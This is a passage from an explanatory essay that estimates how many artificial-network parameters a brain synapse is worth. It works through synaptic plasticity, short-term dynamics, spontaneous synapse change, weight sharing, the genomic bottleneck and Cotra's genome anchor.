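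Raw precision is more useful for estimating how much a weight as coarse as a synapse could store. The 26 synapse sizes fall between the 16 levels of a 4-bit weight and the 256 levels of an 8-bit weight. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's models, a weight with 26 levels would store 75 to 100% as much as a 16-bit weight. A weight with about 3 bits, the corrected estimate for a synapse, would store about 55% as much. Limited precision alone therefore reduces what a synapse could store by less than half. This assumes that the brain can set and read the levels as exactly as a computer does, which is doubtful because synapses release neurotransmitter unreliably.

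The comparison should use retrievable capacities, which can be matched more closely than the full range suggests. Models of synaptic memory mostly use random patterns, so they are better compared with the 3.6 bits for random strings than with the 2 bits for facts. The artificial networks also saw their data many times, so the synaptic limit of 0.083 bits for a single presentation is a poor match. The limits of 0.35 bits for repeated presentations and 0.69 bits for the Willshaw rule are better matches, and they give a k of about 0.1 to 0.2.

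Even this comparison may understate what a synapse can store. The 3.6 bits come from experiments with real networks and a powerful training procedure, while the synaptic figures come from idealised networks with on-off synapses and simple learning rules, so some of the gap may be due to the rules rather than the synapses. If we instead use the limits that hold for any learning rule, 0.83 bits for an on-off weight and Gardner's 2 bits for a weight of unlimited precision, k is about 0.4.

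Wiring could close most of the remaining gap, since the theoretical 2.3 bits per synapse would make k roughly one. That figure is unproven for real circuits, so a k well below one is the safer estimate for now.

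## What does learning change at a synapse?

Learning mainly changes how many receptors a synapse has, how much transmitter it releases and how large its spine is. A single number can summarize how these changes affect the response to one spike, but not to a series of spikes. It also leaves out internal states that may control how easily the synapse changes next. Accounting for either could raise k, the number of parameters per synapse. But synapses also change size a great deal for reasons unrelated to learning, which lowers k.

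### From coincident activity to a larger spine

Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in synaptic strength, and long-term depression is a lasting decrease. At many excitatory synapses both begin at the NMDA receptor. Potentiation then takes five steps:

1. A spike arrives, and the synapse releases glutamate onto the AMPA and NMDA receptors.
2. If the receiving cell's voltage is already high, because other inputs are active or the cell has just fired, magnesium stops blocking the NMDA receptors.
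3. Calcium flows into the spine through the open NMDA receptors.
4. A large, brief rise in calcium switches on the enzyme CaMKII, which can then keep itself active after the calcium has gone.
5. The synapse gains AMPA receptors, so the next spike has a larger effect, and the head of the spine grows.

The second step makes the NMDA receptor a coincidence detector, since it needs both glutamate and a raised voltage. Depression can start at the same receptor. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* (2025) describes the calcium-control hypothesis, according to which a moderate but longer-lasting rise in calcium weakens the synapse. Enzymes called phosphatases then reverse the effects of CaMKII, and the synapse loses receptors.

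A synapse's size and strength don't change exactly together. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) note in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* that after strong stimulation the spine swells first, and the protein scaffold that holds the receptors takes two to three hours to catch up.

### Timing rules and gradient descent

Theorists often condense these steps into a rule about the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires d milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse gains strength, and if it fires d milliseconds after, the synapse loses strength:

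change = +a × e^(−d/τ) or −a × e^(−d/τ)

Here, a is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If a is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the strength by about 0.6%, while a gap of 100 milliseconds has almost no effect.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train an artificial network, changes a weight according to its effect on the error L:

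change = −η × ∂L/∂w

For a unit with one input, where y = w × x and the error is ½(y − target)², the weight changes by −η × (y − target) × x, where the learning rate η sets the step size. With w = 0.8, x = 1, a target of 0.5 and η = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.03 because the output was too high. A timing rule would strengthen a synapse in the same position because its input spike came just before the output spike, regardless of whether the output was correct. In a deep network, ∂L/∂w also depends on the weights in later layers, which a synapse has no obvious way to detect.

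Experiments in living animals show that, at synapses between hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1, a single long calcium event in the dendrites can strengthen inputs that were active within several seconds of it. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) stresses that this needs no repetition and that the input can come before or after the calcium event. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) treats the event as an instructive signal and asks whether the same rule applies outside CA1. This is somewhat closer to supervised learning, but one event reaches many synapses, whereas gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight.

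Synapses on the same neuron can also follow different rules. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) studied neurons in the cortex of mice during learning (*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*). Synapses on the upper (apical) dendrites grew stronger when nearby synapses were active at the same time. Synapses on the lower (basal) dendrites grew stronger when their activity coincided with the neuron's own spikes. Blocking those spikes reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but did not affect the apical ones.

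This evidence is useful because, as *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (2022) points out, most evidence for stable synaptic change comes from brain slices that experimenters stimulated in precise, repeated patterns. None of these rules changes k as a count of connections. They matter for performance because a brain that can't find good strengths for its synapses would get less out of each one than gradient descent gets out of a weight. But the brain could learn faster, since the CA1 rule can give a neuron a preferred location after one trial, while the language models that stored facts at full capacity had seen each fact 1,000 times.

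### Jumps or gradual change?

Gradient descent changes weights in tiny steps. Potentiation looks just as gradual when researchers record from many synapses at once, but single synapses may strengthen abruptly. In *All-or-none potentiation at CA3-CA1 synapses*, Petersen, Malenka and colleagues (1998) stimulated what were probably single connections in the hippocampus and found that each strengthened in a single step, with a threshold that differed between connections.

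In *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events*, O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang (2005) extended this to depression. They stimulated one input once a second in hippocampal slices from young rats, and paired some of the stimuli with a change in the receiving cell's voltage. They saw 21 increases in synaptic strength and 12 decreases. Strong synapses produced an average current of about 12 picoamperes and weak ones about 6, whether they had started in that state or switched into it. The best estimate of how long a change took was zero seconds, with a 90% confidence interval that reached 51 seconds.

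The curves are smooth because synapses jump at different times. Potentiation came after 1 to 26 pairings and depression after 16 to 112, so a population of synapses that each jump once will seem to change gradually. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that each jump amounts to one bit. In their slices, about three-quarters of the synapses started out weak, which lowers the average information in a synapse's state to about 0.8 bits.

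However, they followed the synapses for only 1 to 21 minutes after a jump, and they expected slower changes to be more continuous. The heights of the two levels also varied between synapses. Enoki, Hu and colleagues (2009) used an optical method and concluded instead that the change is graded, in *Expression of long-term plasticity at individual synapses in hippocampus is graded, bidirectional*. They located most of the change on the sending side of the synapse. The spine sizes that Bartol and colleagues measured also show no sign of just two levels.

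A map of mouse visual cortex offers a way to reconcile these results. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes 1,960 reconstructed synapses between neurons of one type. The spine volumes fitted a mixture of two overlapping groups, 77% small and 23% large. A typical large spine had about 4.5 times the volume of a typical small one. Each synapse's size could therefore combine a two-valued part, small or large, with a continuous part.

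Dorkenwald and colleagues looked at 160 pairs of neurons joined by exactly two synapses to find out which part of spine size reflected a shared history. If one of the two synapses belonged to the large group, the other usually did too, but the continuous parts of their sizes were not correlated. This is what one would expect if learning moves a synapse between the small and large groups and the remaining variation comes from random drift. With 23% of synapses in the large group, group membership holds at most 0.78 bits, far less than the 3 to 5 bits in spine size as a whole.

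However, this evidence does not justify treating every synapse as a switch. The statistical support for two separate peaks was borderline (p = 0.04), the tissue came from one mouse, and the two groups disappeared when the analysis included a broader range of cortical synapses.

Models can also combine gradual change with two end states. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025) describes one by Graupner and Brunel in which calcium moves a synapse's strength continuously between 0 and 1. Once the calcium is gone, strengths above 0.5 drift up towards the strong state and those below 0.5 drift down to the weak one. An experimenter could therefore find either graded strengths or two levels, depending on when they measured.

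### The response to a series of spikes

Whatever its long-term strength, a synapse's response also depends on how recently it was active. Each release uses up transmitter, which weakens the next response. Leftover calcium at the end of the axon makes release more likely, which strengthens it. Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram described both effects in the late 1990s with a model that is still standard. The response to the nth spike is

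response = A × uₙ × xₙ

A is the response if the synapse released all its transmitter at once, xₙ is the fraction of transmitter available, and uₙ is the fraction of this that the spike releases. After a gap of Δt, the next spike meets the values

uₙ₊₁ = U + uₙ × (1 − U) × e^(−Δt/τ_f)

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − [1 − xₙ × (1 − uₙ)] × e^(−Δt/τ_r)

The constant U is the fraction of transmitter that a rested synapse releases, τ_r is the time constant for replacing transmitter, and τ_f is the time constant with which the boost to release fades. A rested synapse has u = U and x = 1, so its initial strength is A × U.

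Suppose two synapses both have an initial strength of 1 millivolt. The first has A = 2 millivolts, U = 0.5 and τ_r = 800 milliseconds, with no boost. The second has A = 10 millivolts, U = 0.1, τ_r = 100 milliseconds and τ_f = 1,000 milliseconds. Four spikes arrive 50 milliseconds apart.

| Spike | First synapse | Second synapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 mV | 1.00 mV |
| 2 | 0.53 mV | 1.74 mV |
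| 3 | 0.31 mV | 2.22 mV |
| 4 | 0.21 mV | 2.51 mV |

By the fourth spike, the second synapse is about twelve times as strong as the first. After several seconds of silence, both are back at about 1 millivolt, so testing them with single spikes would not reveal the difference.

Real synapses can change even more. In *Plasticity-dependent, full detonation at hippocampal mossy fiber–CA3 pyramidal neuron synapses*, Vyleta, Borges-Merjane and Jonas (2016) stimulated single axon terminals in slices of rat brain. At first, stimulating one terminal did not make the target neuron fire. After they induced short-term plasticity, stimulating the same terminal made the neuron fire reliably.

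The model needs four constants per synapse, A, U, τ_r and τ_f, where an artificial connection has one weight. A constant counts as a parameter only if learning can set it separately at each synapse, so k may be less than 4. Learning can plausibly set A by adding receptors, and U by changing release, as the result from Enoki and colleagues suggests. If the time constants τ_r and τ_f depend mainly on the types of cell involved, thousands of synapses share them, much as an artificial network can reuse one weight in many places. The values of u and x change with every spike, and the changes fade within seconds, so they correspond to a network's temporary activity rather than to its parameters.

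### Hidden states

Two synapses with the same strength may also differ in how easily they change. Theorists proposed this to slow the overwriting of old memories. Consider N synapses with two strengths each. Every new memory calls for a random half of them to be strong and the rest weak, and each synapse obeys with probability q. After t further memories, the trace of the first one, relative to the noise from the others, is

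q × √N × (1 − q)^t

With q = 0.1 and a million synapses, the trace starts at 100 times the noise level and drops to that level after about 44 memories. Increasing the number of synapses to a hundred million extends this to only about 66 memories. Lowering q slows the forgetting but weakens the initial trace.

In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott suggested the cascade model as a way around this trade-off. A synapse still has two strengths, but each has several hidden levels. A signal to strengthen a synapse that is already strong, or weaken one that is already weak, can push it to a deeper level. The chance of switching strength halves with each level, falling to 1 in 512 at the tenth. A synapse that does switch goes to the top level of the other strength, where it can easily change again. The population therefore always contains some synapses that learn quickly and some that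 forget slowly.

In 2016, Marcus Benna and Fusi replaced the levels with a chain of continuous variables, which they compared to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The beakers get larger along the row and the tubes get narrower, so a change spreads slowly to the later beakers and then flows back to restore the first. If each beaker responds four times more slowly than the one before, adding ten beakers makes the slowest response about a million times slower.

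| Model | How a memory's trace fades | Lifetime with 100 times as many synapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two states, q = 0.1 | exponentially | 1.5 times as long |
| Cascade | roughly as 1/t | about 10 times as long |
| Chain of variables | roughly as 1/√t | about 100 times as long |

(The last two rows assume that the synapses have enough levels or variables to cover the longer lifetime.)

The evidence for such chains in real synapses is indirect. *Synaptic Metaplasticity Underlies Tetanic Potentiation in Lymnaea* uses a related model to explain an experiment on a pond snail, in which heavy use of a synapse left a lasting change. In the model, the memory of the stimulation is stored in a deep level, and a switch representing CaMKII then freezes the synapse.

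Whether hidden states should count towards k depends on what one counts in an artificial network. Adam, a widely used optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight while it trains a network:

m ← 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v ← 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

Here g is the latest gradient. Adam moves the weight in proportion to m ÷ √v, so two equal weights can respond differently to the same new example. Training a billion-parameter model this way means storing three billion numbers, but developers don't count the averages as parameters, and they can delete them after training without changing any output. By that convention, a hidden state that only controls how easily a synapse changes is part of the learning procedure and adds nothing to k.

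The analogy doesn't hold for the deep beakers in Benna and Fusi's model. Adam's first average loses about two-thirds of its value within ten steps, so it retains little information about the distant past. A deep beaker works as storage because it can keep an old memory after newer ones have obscured it in the visible strength, and then restore it. The brain also keeps learning, so it never reaches a point where these variables could be discarded.

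### Change without learning

Storing anything in a synapse requires it to stay roughly as learning left it. Dvorkin and Ziv tested how far this holds with cultured neurons from rat cortex. They attached a fluorescent label to a scaffold protein whose amount tracks the size of a synapse, and followed individual synapses for days. Over 48 hours, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean. For comparison, they cite an average growth of 33% after experimenters deliberately induce potentiation. When they blocked all spikes with a toxin, synapses still varied by 23 to 24%. (Blocking activity also makes synapses grow to compensate, so not all of that is random.)

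To separate history from chance, Dvorkin and Ziv used the same kind of pairs as Bartol and colleagues, synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite, and measured how far they grew and shrank together. Their sizes had an average correlation of only 0.34 over two days. Synapses from different axons had a correlation as low as 0.06, and the microscope could have detected at most 0.78 if the sizes had moved in perfect unison. The share of size change due to specific activity is then

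(0.34 − 0.06) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.36

and the share due to spontaneous change at each synapse is (0.78 − 0.34) ÷ 0.78, or 0.56. The small remainder affects the whole cell. They round these to about 40%, 50% and 10%, and put the ratio of signal to noise at roughly 0.7. If both followed normal distributions, a change in size would carry ½ log₂(1 + 0.7), or about 0.4 bits, about the activity that caused it.

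Dvorkin and Ziv argue that paired synapses match no better in real brains than in culture. The sizes had a correlation of 0.23 in 124 pairs from mouse neocortex, the same as in culture. This is their answer to the objection that learning might have more control over synapse size in a living brain, because cultured neurons lack the chemical signals that regulate plasticity there. They also say that the spine volumes in Bartol and colleagues' 17 pairs differed by a factor of about 2 on average. This is hard to reconcile with the median variation of 0.083 in those pairs, unless a few of them matched very badly. Either way, the estimate of 26 sizes comes from an unusually well-matched sample.

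Spines also appear and disappear. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (Rais and Wiegert, 2026) reports that estimates for the CA1 area of living mice range from high stability to almost complete replacement within a few weeks. Many of those studies used repeated anaesthesia, which itself affects spines. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain* (2014) reports that most short-lived spines are failed attempts to form a synapse. Counting them makes working connections look less stable than they are.

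Rais and Wiegert recorded both the activity and the shape of synapses in awake mice. Every four days for 16 days, they stimulated the same input neurons with light and measured calcium in 929 spines. Of the 175 spines that ever responded, about four in five responded in only one session. But the share of spines that responded on each dendrite stayed about the same across sessions, and so did the dendrite's total response.

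These results suggest an argument against the idea that synapses store memories. Some memories last for years, so if synaptic strengths store them, the strengths would have to last too. But much of a synapse's size seems to be due to chance, and some synapses vanish within weeks.

Memories probably survive fluctuations in individual synapses because each memory depends on many of them. Dvorkin and Ziv mention an estimate that learning one motor skill changes about 410,000 synapses in a mouse. Independent fluctuations average out in such a large group. With 100 synapses doing the same job, the noise in their average is a tenth of the noise in one. But if 100 synapses together act as one reliable weight, k for that job is 0.01, so averaging is a poor defence of the simple assumption.

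A better reply in defence of a high k is that the synapses that matter are more stable than the rest. In Rais and Wiegert's mice, the spines that responded were larger than the others and more likely to last the whole experiment. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, imaged the frontal cortex of mice learning to fear a stimulus. They inferred from a statistical model that activity during learning protected a spine from later elimination and made the loss of its neighbours more likely. If learning mainly sets the switch that Dorkenwald and colleagues propose, the continuous part of a synapse's size can also drift without erasing what was learned.

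Some traces of learning last. In *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal* (2021), animals learned to go left or right depending on a sound, which left a pattern of stronger and weaker synapses between the auditory cortex and the striatum, a deeper region. The pattern remained after the animals learned the opposite rule. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) found that the ranking of spines in CA1 by volume stayed moderately consistent over 13 days. This consistency is enough for a coarse memory, but not for one that depends on 26 exact sizes.

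Dvorkin and Ziv also suggest that random change may be useful because it lets a network try new configurations. If so, the change would help the brain learn without adding to what each synapse stores.

### Effects on parameters per synapse

The table uses 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure for language models that memorised random strings, and leaves out information in the wiring.

| Finding | Sense of equivalence | Effect on k |
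| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning sets one of two strengths | Information | At most 0.78 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.2 |
| Over half of size change is spontaneous | Information | About 0.4 ÷ 3.6, or 0.1 |
| Responses depend on recent spikes | Count | 2 if learning sets A and U separately, 4 if it also sets both time constants |
| Hidden states control how easily a synapse changes | Count | None, as with an optimiser's averages |
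| Hidden states restore old strengths | Information | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| Plasticity rules use local signals | Performance | Lower if they find worse strengths than gradient descent, by an unknown amount |

The rows can't be multiplied together, because the 0.2 and the 0.1 are two estimates of the same quantity, and a synapse with two learnable constants doesn't store twice as much if noise blurs both. The separate control of A and U is the upward correction with the most direct experimental support, and it is at most a factor of two.

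## Can every connection be set independently?

Each synapse can change independently, but a brain may need many synapses to have nearly the same strength, and genetic rules or chance may set the strengths of many others. An artificial network can store one weight and use it in many places. For some visual tasks, the brain may therefore need hundreds of synapses where an artificial network needs one parameter, which would lower k, the number of parameters per synapse.

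### A network with more connections than parameters

LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten characters, is a convenient example because LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give its size layer by layer. It takes an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and its first layer looks for small features such as edges. The layer has six filters, each with 25 weights for a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, plus a bias. LeNet-5 applies every filter at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, with a separate unit for each position:

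6 × (25 + 1) = 156 parameters

156 × 784 = 122,304 connections

(The count treats a bias as a connection.) A network that reuses filters across an image in this way is called convolutional.

| Layer | Parameters | Connections | Connections per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First filters | 156 | 122,304 | 784 |
| First averaging layer | 12 | 5,880 | 490 |
| Second filters | 1,516 | 151,600 | 100 |
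| Second averaging layer | 32 | 2,000 | 62.5 |
| Two fully connected layers | 58,284 | 58,284 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 840 | none trained |
| Total | 60,000 | 340,908 | 5.7 |

(LeCun and colleagues print 156,000 connections for the second filters and 345,308 in total. But 1,516 parameters at 100 positions each make 151,600, so the table uses a slightly lower total. They set the 840 output connections by hand.)

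Brain tissue with one synapse per connection would need 340,908 synapses to do the same job as 60,000 parameters, so k would be about 0.18. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two filter layers, where 273,904 connections share 1,672 parameters. For those layers alone, k would be about 0.006.

A computer can share weights because it stores each filter once and uses the same numbers at every position. During training, it adds up the corrections from all the positions and applies the total to the stored copy. Synapses change in response to local signals, so if a neuron in the visual cortex learns to detect a vertical edge, nothing copies its synaptic strengths to the neurons that respond to other parts of the scene. Those neurons have to learn the same pattern with their own synapses. LeCun and colleagues expected that an artificial network without weight sharing could also learn similar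 weights at many locations, but only with a very large number of training examples.

But the ratio in LeNet-5 applies to k only when a network has to do the same thing in many places at once, as in vision. Even in vision, the brain can reuse synapses by moving the eyes so that different objects fall on the same part of the retina. A language model reuses its weights from one word to the next, and a brain can similarly pass each word of a sentence through the same synapses in turn. Weight sharing therefore probably lowers k much more for the visual cortex than for areas that handle language.

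### Can a brain approximate weight sharing?

Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, compared convolutional networks with locally connected ones. In both, each unit sees a small patch of the image, but the units of a locally connected network don't share weights, so it has more free parameters. Both kinds learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million training images. The convolutional network's first guess was right for 63.5% of test images, and the locally connected network's for 46.7%.

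One possible remedy is to show the network several shifted copies of each image, roughly as eye movements do for an animal. This closed only part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of small images in ten classes, the locally connected network was 7.4 percentage points behind without the copies and 3.3 with 16 per image. Pogodin and colleagues point out that an animal sees only a handful of shifted views of each image.

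Their other remedy is a sleep-like phase that pulls the weights of different neurons towards a common value. Sideways connections within the layers arrange the neurons into groups and give every neuron in a group the same input, x. Each neuron then adjusts its weight according to

change in wᵢ ∝ −(zᵢ − z̄) × x − γ × (wᵢ − sᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the neuron's response, z̄ is the group's average response, and sᵢ is the weight at the start of the phase. The first term weakens the weights of neurons that respond more than average and strengthens those of neurons that respond less. The second term, with a small constant γ, stops the group from drifting away from what it had learned. For example, if γ were 0.01 and both neurons in a pair had an input of 1, starting weights of 0.2 and 0.6 would settle at about 0.398 and 0.402.

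The locally connected network reached 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet when it shared weights after every batch of 256 images, almost matching the convolutional network. Its accuracy fell to 59.3% with sharing every 10 batches and 54.5% with sharing every 100. Pogodin and colleagues consider sharing after every batch too frequent to happen during sleep, but they expect less frequent sharing to work better if learning is slower. The networks that shared every batch or every 10 batches also matched primate visual recordings and behavioural data, taken together, slightly better than the convolutional network did.

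This makes approximate sharing in the brain plausible, though each ImageNet result comes from a single training run. To save time, the team set the weights in the large networks directly to their group averages and simulated the sleep phase only in small networks, where it took minutes of simulated time. The scheme also needs very precise sideways connections that stay silent while the animal is awake.

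Even if the brain does work this way, it saves no synapses, because each copy still occupies its own synapse after the sleep phase makes the copies match. The brain would come close to the performance of a convolutional network but would still need the larger number of connections, so k by performance would stay low.

### What the genome can specify

Development offers another way to get similar circuits in many places, since one genetic rule can guide the growth of all of them. The genome has to rely on such rules because, as noted earlier, it can specify very little of the wiring directly. It has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, each of which is one of four types and so holds 2 bits:

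3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

The genome holds one bit for every 33,000 synapses, too little to record even whether each synapse is weak or strong. Recording each synapse's size, out of the 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues estimated, would take about 160,000 times as much information as the genome holds.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, makes a similar calculation for the wiring. Specifying the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He says the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small, which is slightly more than the factor of about 600,000 these figures give. With the more realistic 3.2 bits per synapse derived earlier from the geometry of axons and dendrites, the genome is still about 100,000 times too small for 200 trillion synapses.

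The limit doesn't apply to every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one bit for every possible connection between its neurons would take about 90,000 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of the worm's genome at up to 200 million bits. The genome could therefore list every connection, and the wiring is much the same from worm to worm.

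Zador argues more broadly that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves very little time for learning. Some closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, even when raised by mothers of the other species. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of turtles that head out to sea after hatching. Since the genome can't store a wiring diagram for a mammal, Zador concludes that evolution has produced compact rules for growing useful circuits. He calls this limit on storage the genomic bottleneck, and suggests that it may favour general-purpose wiring over solutions that fit one situation too closely.

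The argument is strong for animals that act competently soon after birth. It applies less to adult humans, who, as Zador acknowledges, spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Unlike animals, artificial networks usually start from random weights, so training has to supply both what evolution gave the animal and what the animal learns. A fair comparison therefore can't leave out synapses just because their wiring is innate.

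### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how few numbers can specify a network that works without further training. They used a small artificial network to represent the genome and a large one to represent the brain. Each unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

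To find a good genome, the team trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for a network that recognises handwritten digits. That network had 636,010 parameters, and one version of its genome had 1,973.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
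| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on each task. Shuffling the digit network's weights reduced its accuracy to that level, so its ability depended on where each weight was. Networks that play the video game BeamRider kept nearly all of their initial performance when compressed up to about 3,500-fold. In a simulation where a two-legged cheetah learns to run, performance was excellent at 4.9-fold compression and declined modestly beyond that.

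In the digit network with 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers determine all the weights, so k for its innate ability is about 0.003. Brain circuits that work at birth may likewise have many synapses whose strengths follow from a much shorter description.

It is unclear how far this extends to a whole brain. The human genome would have to compress the brain's connections by a factor of tens of thousands or more, well beyond the best result here. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, which would allow much greater compression for larger networks. That minimum is enough to give each unit a distinct label, but it doesn't guarantee good performance. Their method also lets the trained weights reshape the genome, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their DNA.

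The compact rules didn't always help with new tasks. A network initialized from a genome fitted to handwritten digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one initialized with random weights. But for learning to read house numbers, starting from a genome fitted to CIFAR-10 worked as well as copying all the trained weights, and the genome contained 92 times fewer values. On CIFAR-10 itself, the genome improved the network's initial performance but didn't make it learn any faster afterwards.

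### Learned or random?

Chance affects how a brain grows, so we can't conclude that nearly all the information in its synapses beyond the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits is learned. Shuvaev and colleagues note that developmental rules are often random, and give the example of a rule that connects each neuron to an average of 10% of its neighbours.

Suppose every cortical neuron followed that rule with 1,000 neighbours. Describing which connections one neuron ended up with would take

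1,000 × H(0.1) ≈ 470 bits

where H(0.1) is the information in an event with a probability of 10%. For 16 billion neurons, the total is about 7.5 × 10¹² bits, over a thousand times what the genome holds. Yet the genome supplied only a short rule, and experience supplied nothing.

Random connections may still be useful, because other synapses can learn to use the signals they produce. But their exact pattern may not matter, in which case an artificial network could recreate an equivalent pattern with a random number generator instead of storing it. Counting each of these synapses as a parameter would then overstate the size of the artificial model.

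Filling every synapse with learned information would also take a lot of learning. Storing one learned bit in each of 200 trillion synapses over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, requires

2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 200,000 bits per second

day and night. The senses may deliver that much raw data, but a great deal of it is repetitive, and how much the brain keeps is unknown.

The genome's size limits how much detail can be innate, but not what synapses can learn later. A synapse that formed by chance or under a genetic rule can still change and store a memory. We therefore can't infer from the genome's size how much of the remaining detail comes from learning and how much from chance.

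### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor makes the opposite choice to counting synapses. Its 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, amount to one for every 270,000 synapses. (The choice of one byte per parameter is only a convention. At the 3.6 bits that language models stored per parameter, the genome would fill about 1.7 billion parameters, a small difference next to the three orders of magnitude that Cotra allows in each direction.)

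Cotra's idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that could grow large brains, and human researchers might be able to do the same. She keeps the model's computation at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and gives it a long horizon, averaging about five subjective years, because evolution needed a comparable time to test each genome. The median training requirement is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Under her long-horizon hypothesis with a brain-sized parameter count, it is about 10³⁸ FLOP, some 30,000 times more.

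Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could soon build such a model. Each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second, compared with about 30 in her main estimate. That would be a large step from training a general-purpose network towards programming one by hand, and she thought it would require much more specific knowledge. If it were easy to get good results with so few parameters, researchers would probably have done so already to save computing. She also saw little evidence that gradient descent could search this kind of space effectively.

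A comparison with mice gave her a further reason. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so under the genome anchor her video-game model, a tenth the size of a mouse brain, would also have 750 million parameters. With one hour of experience per parameter, training it would take

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

In 2020 this would have cost about $2.25 million. No such model existed at the time, despite various attempts, and Cotra took that as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

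She found another interpretation more convincing, though still doubtful. An ordinary large network might need long-horizon examples only for the small part of its abilities that evolution had to encode. The genome would then limit how many of those examples it needed, while the network could have many more parameters.

The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues give the genome anchor some support, since gradient descent found small networks that generate capable large ones. But the team also trained the large network in every cycle, so they still searched through its weights. The anchor also covers only what an animal starts with. A model with a genome-sized set of parameters would still need somewhere to store what it learned during its lifetime. In the brain, that storage presumably includes synapses.

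### Evidence from wiring diagrams

A connectome, or map of the connections in a nervous system, lets researchers build an artificial network with the wiring of a real one. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that handles vision.

A network based on a connectome can have far fewer free parameters than connections if the modeller assumes that all synapses between the same two cell types have equal strength. Suppose a piece of tissue has 50 cell types and a million connections. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ordered pairs of types, so training has to find at most 2,500 strengths. If the network then predicted the tissue's activity well, most differences between individual synapses would probably be unimportant for the task.

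Dividing 2,500 by a million would still give too low a value for k, because the free parameters don't include the wiring, which the modeller takes from the map. A network that started without the map would have to learn which neurons connect or get this from a rule.

A map of a neuron's synapses alone also isn't enough to predict whether the neuron will fire. Suppose a neuron receives six excitatory synapses and three inhibitory ones, and all the inputs are active. If every synapse has the same strength, excitation exceeds inhibition by six to three. If each inhibitory synapse is three times as strong as an excitatory one, inhibition exceeds excitation by nine to six. The map would show the same number of synapses in both cases.

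Some analyses of the fly connectome found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily through the whole brain. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons best describe the brain's activity, and that stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. The paper concludes that experimenters will have to disturb neurons directly to find out how far signals travel. Similar experiments would be needed to learn how many synaptic strengths can change without affecting what a circuit does. The results from flies may still not apply to the human cortex, because most insect behaviour is innate, as Zador notes, and human synapses may depend much more on individual experience.

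## Is memory also stored outside synapses?

Some memory is probably stored outside synapses, but the amounts found in experiments are tiny compared with what synapses could hold. Learning can change how easily a whole neuron fires, and single cells in the cerebellum seem to remember time intervals, but neither adds noticeably to the implied parameter count. Memory in molecules such as RNA could add a lot if every neuron stored more than about a thousand bits this way, but no experiment has come close to showing that.

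### Evidence for storage in synapses

The standard view is that lasting memories are stored in the brain's synapses. Part of the evidence is that memories and synaptic changes last about equally long. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a memory lasting minutes accompanies a synaptic change lasting minutes to hours (Mayford et al., 2012). Repeated, spaced training produces a memory and a synaptic change that both last days to weeks.

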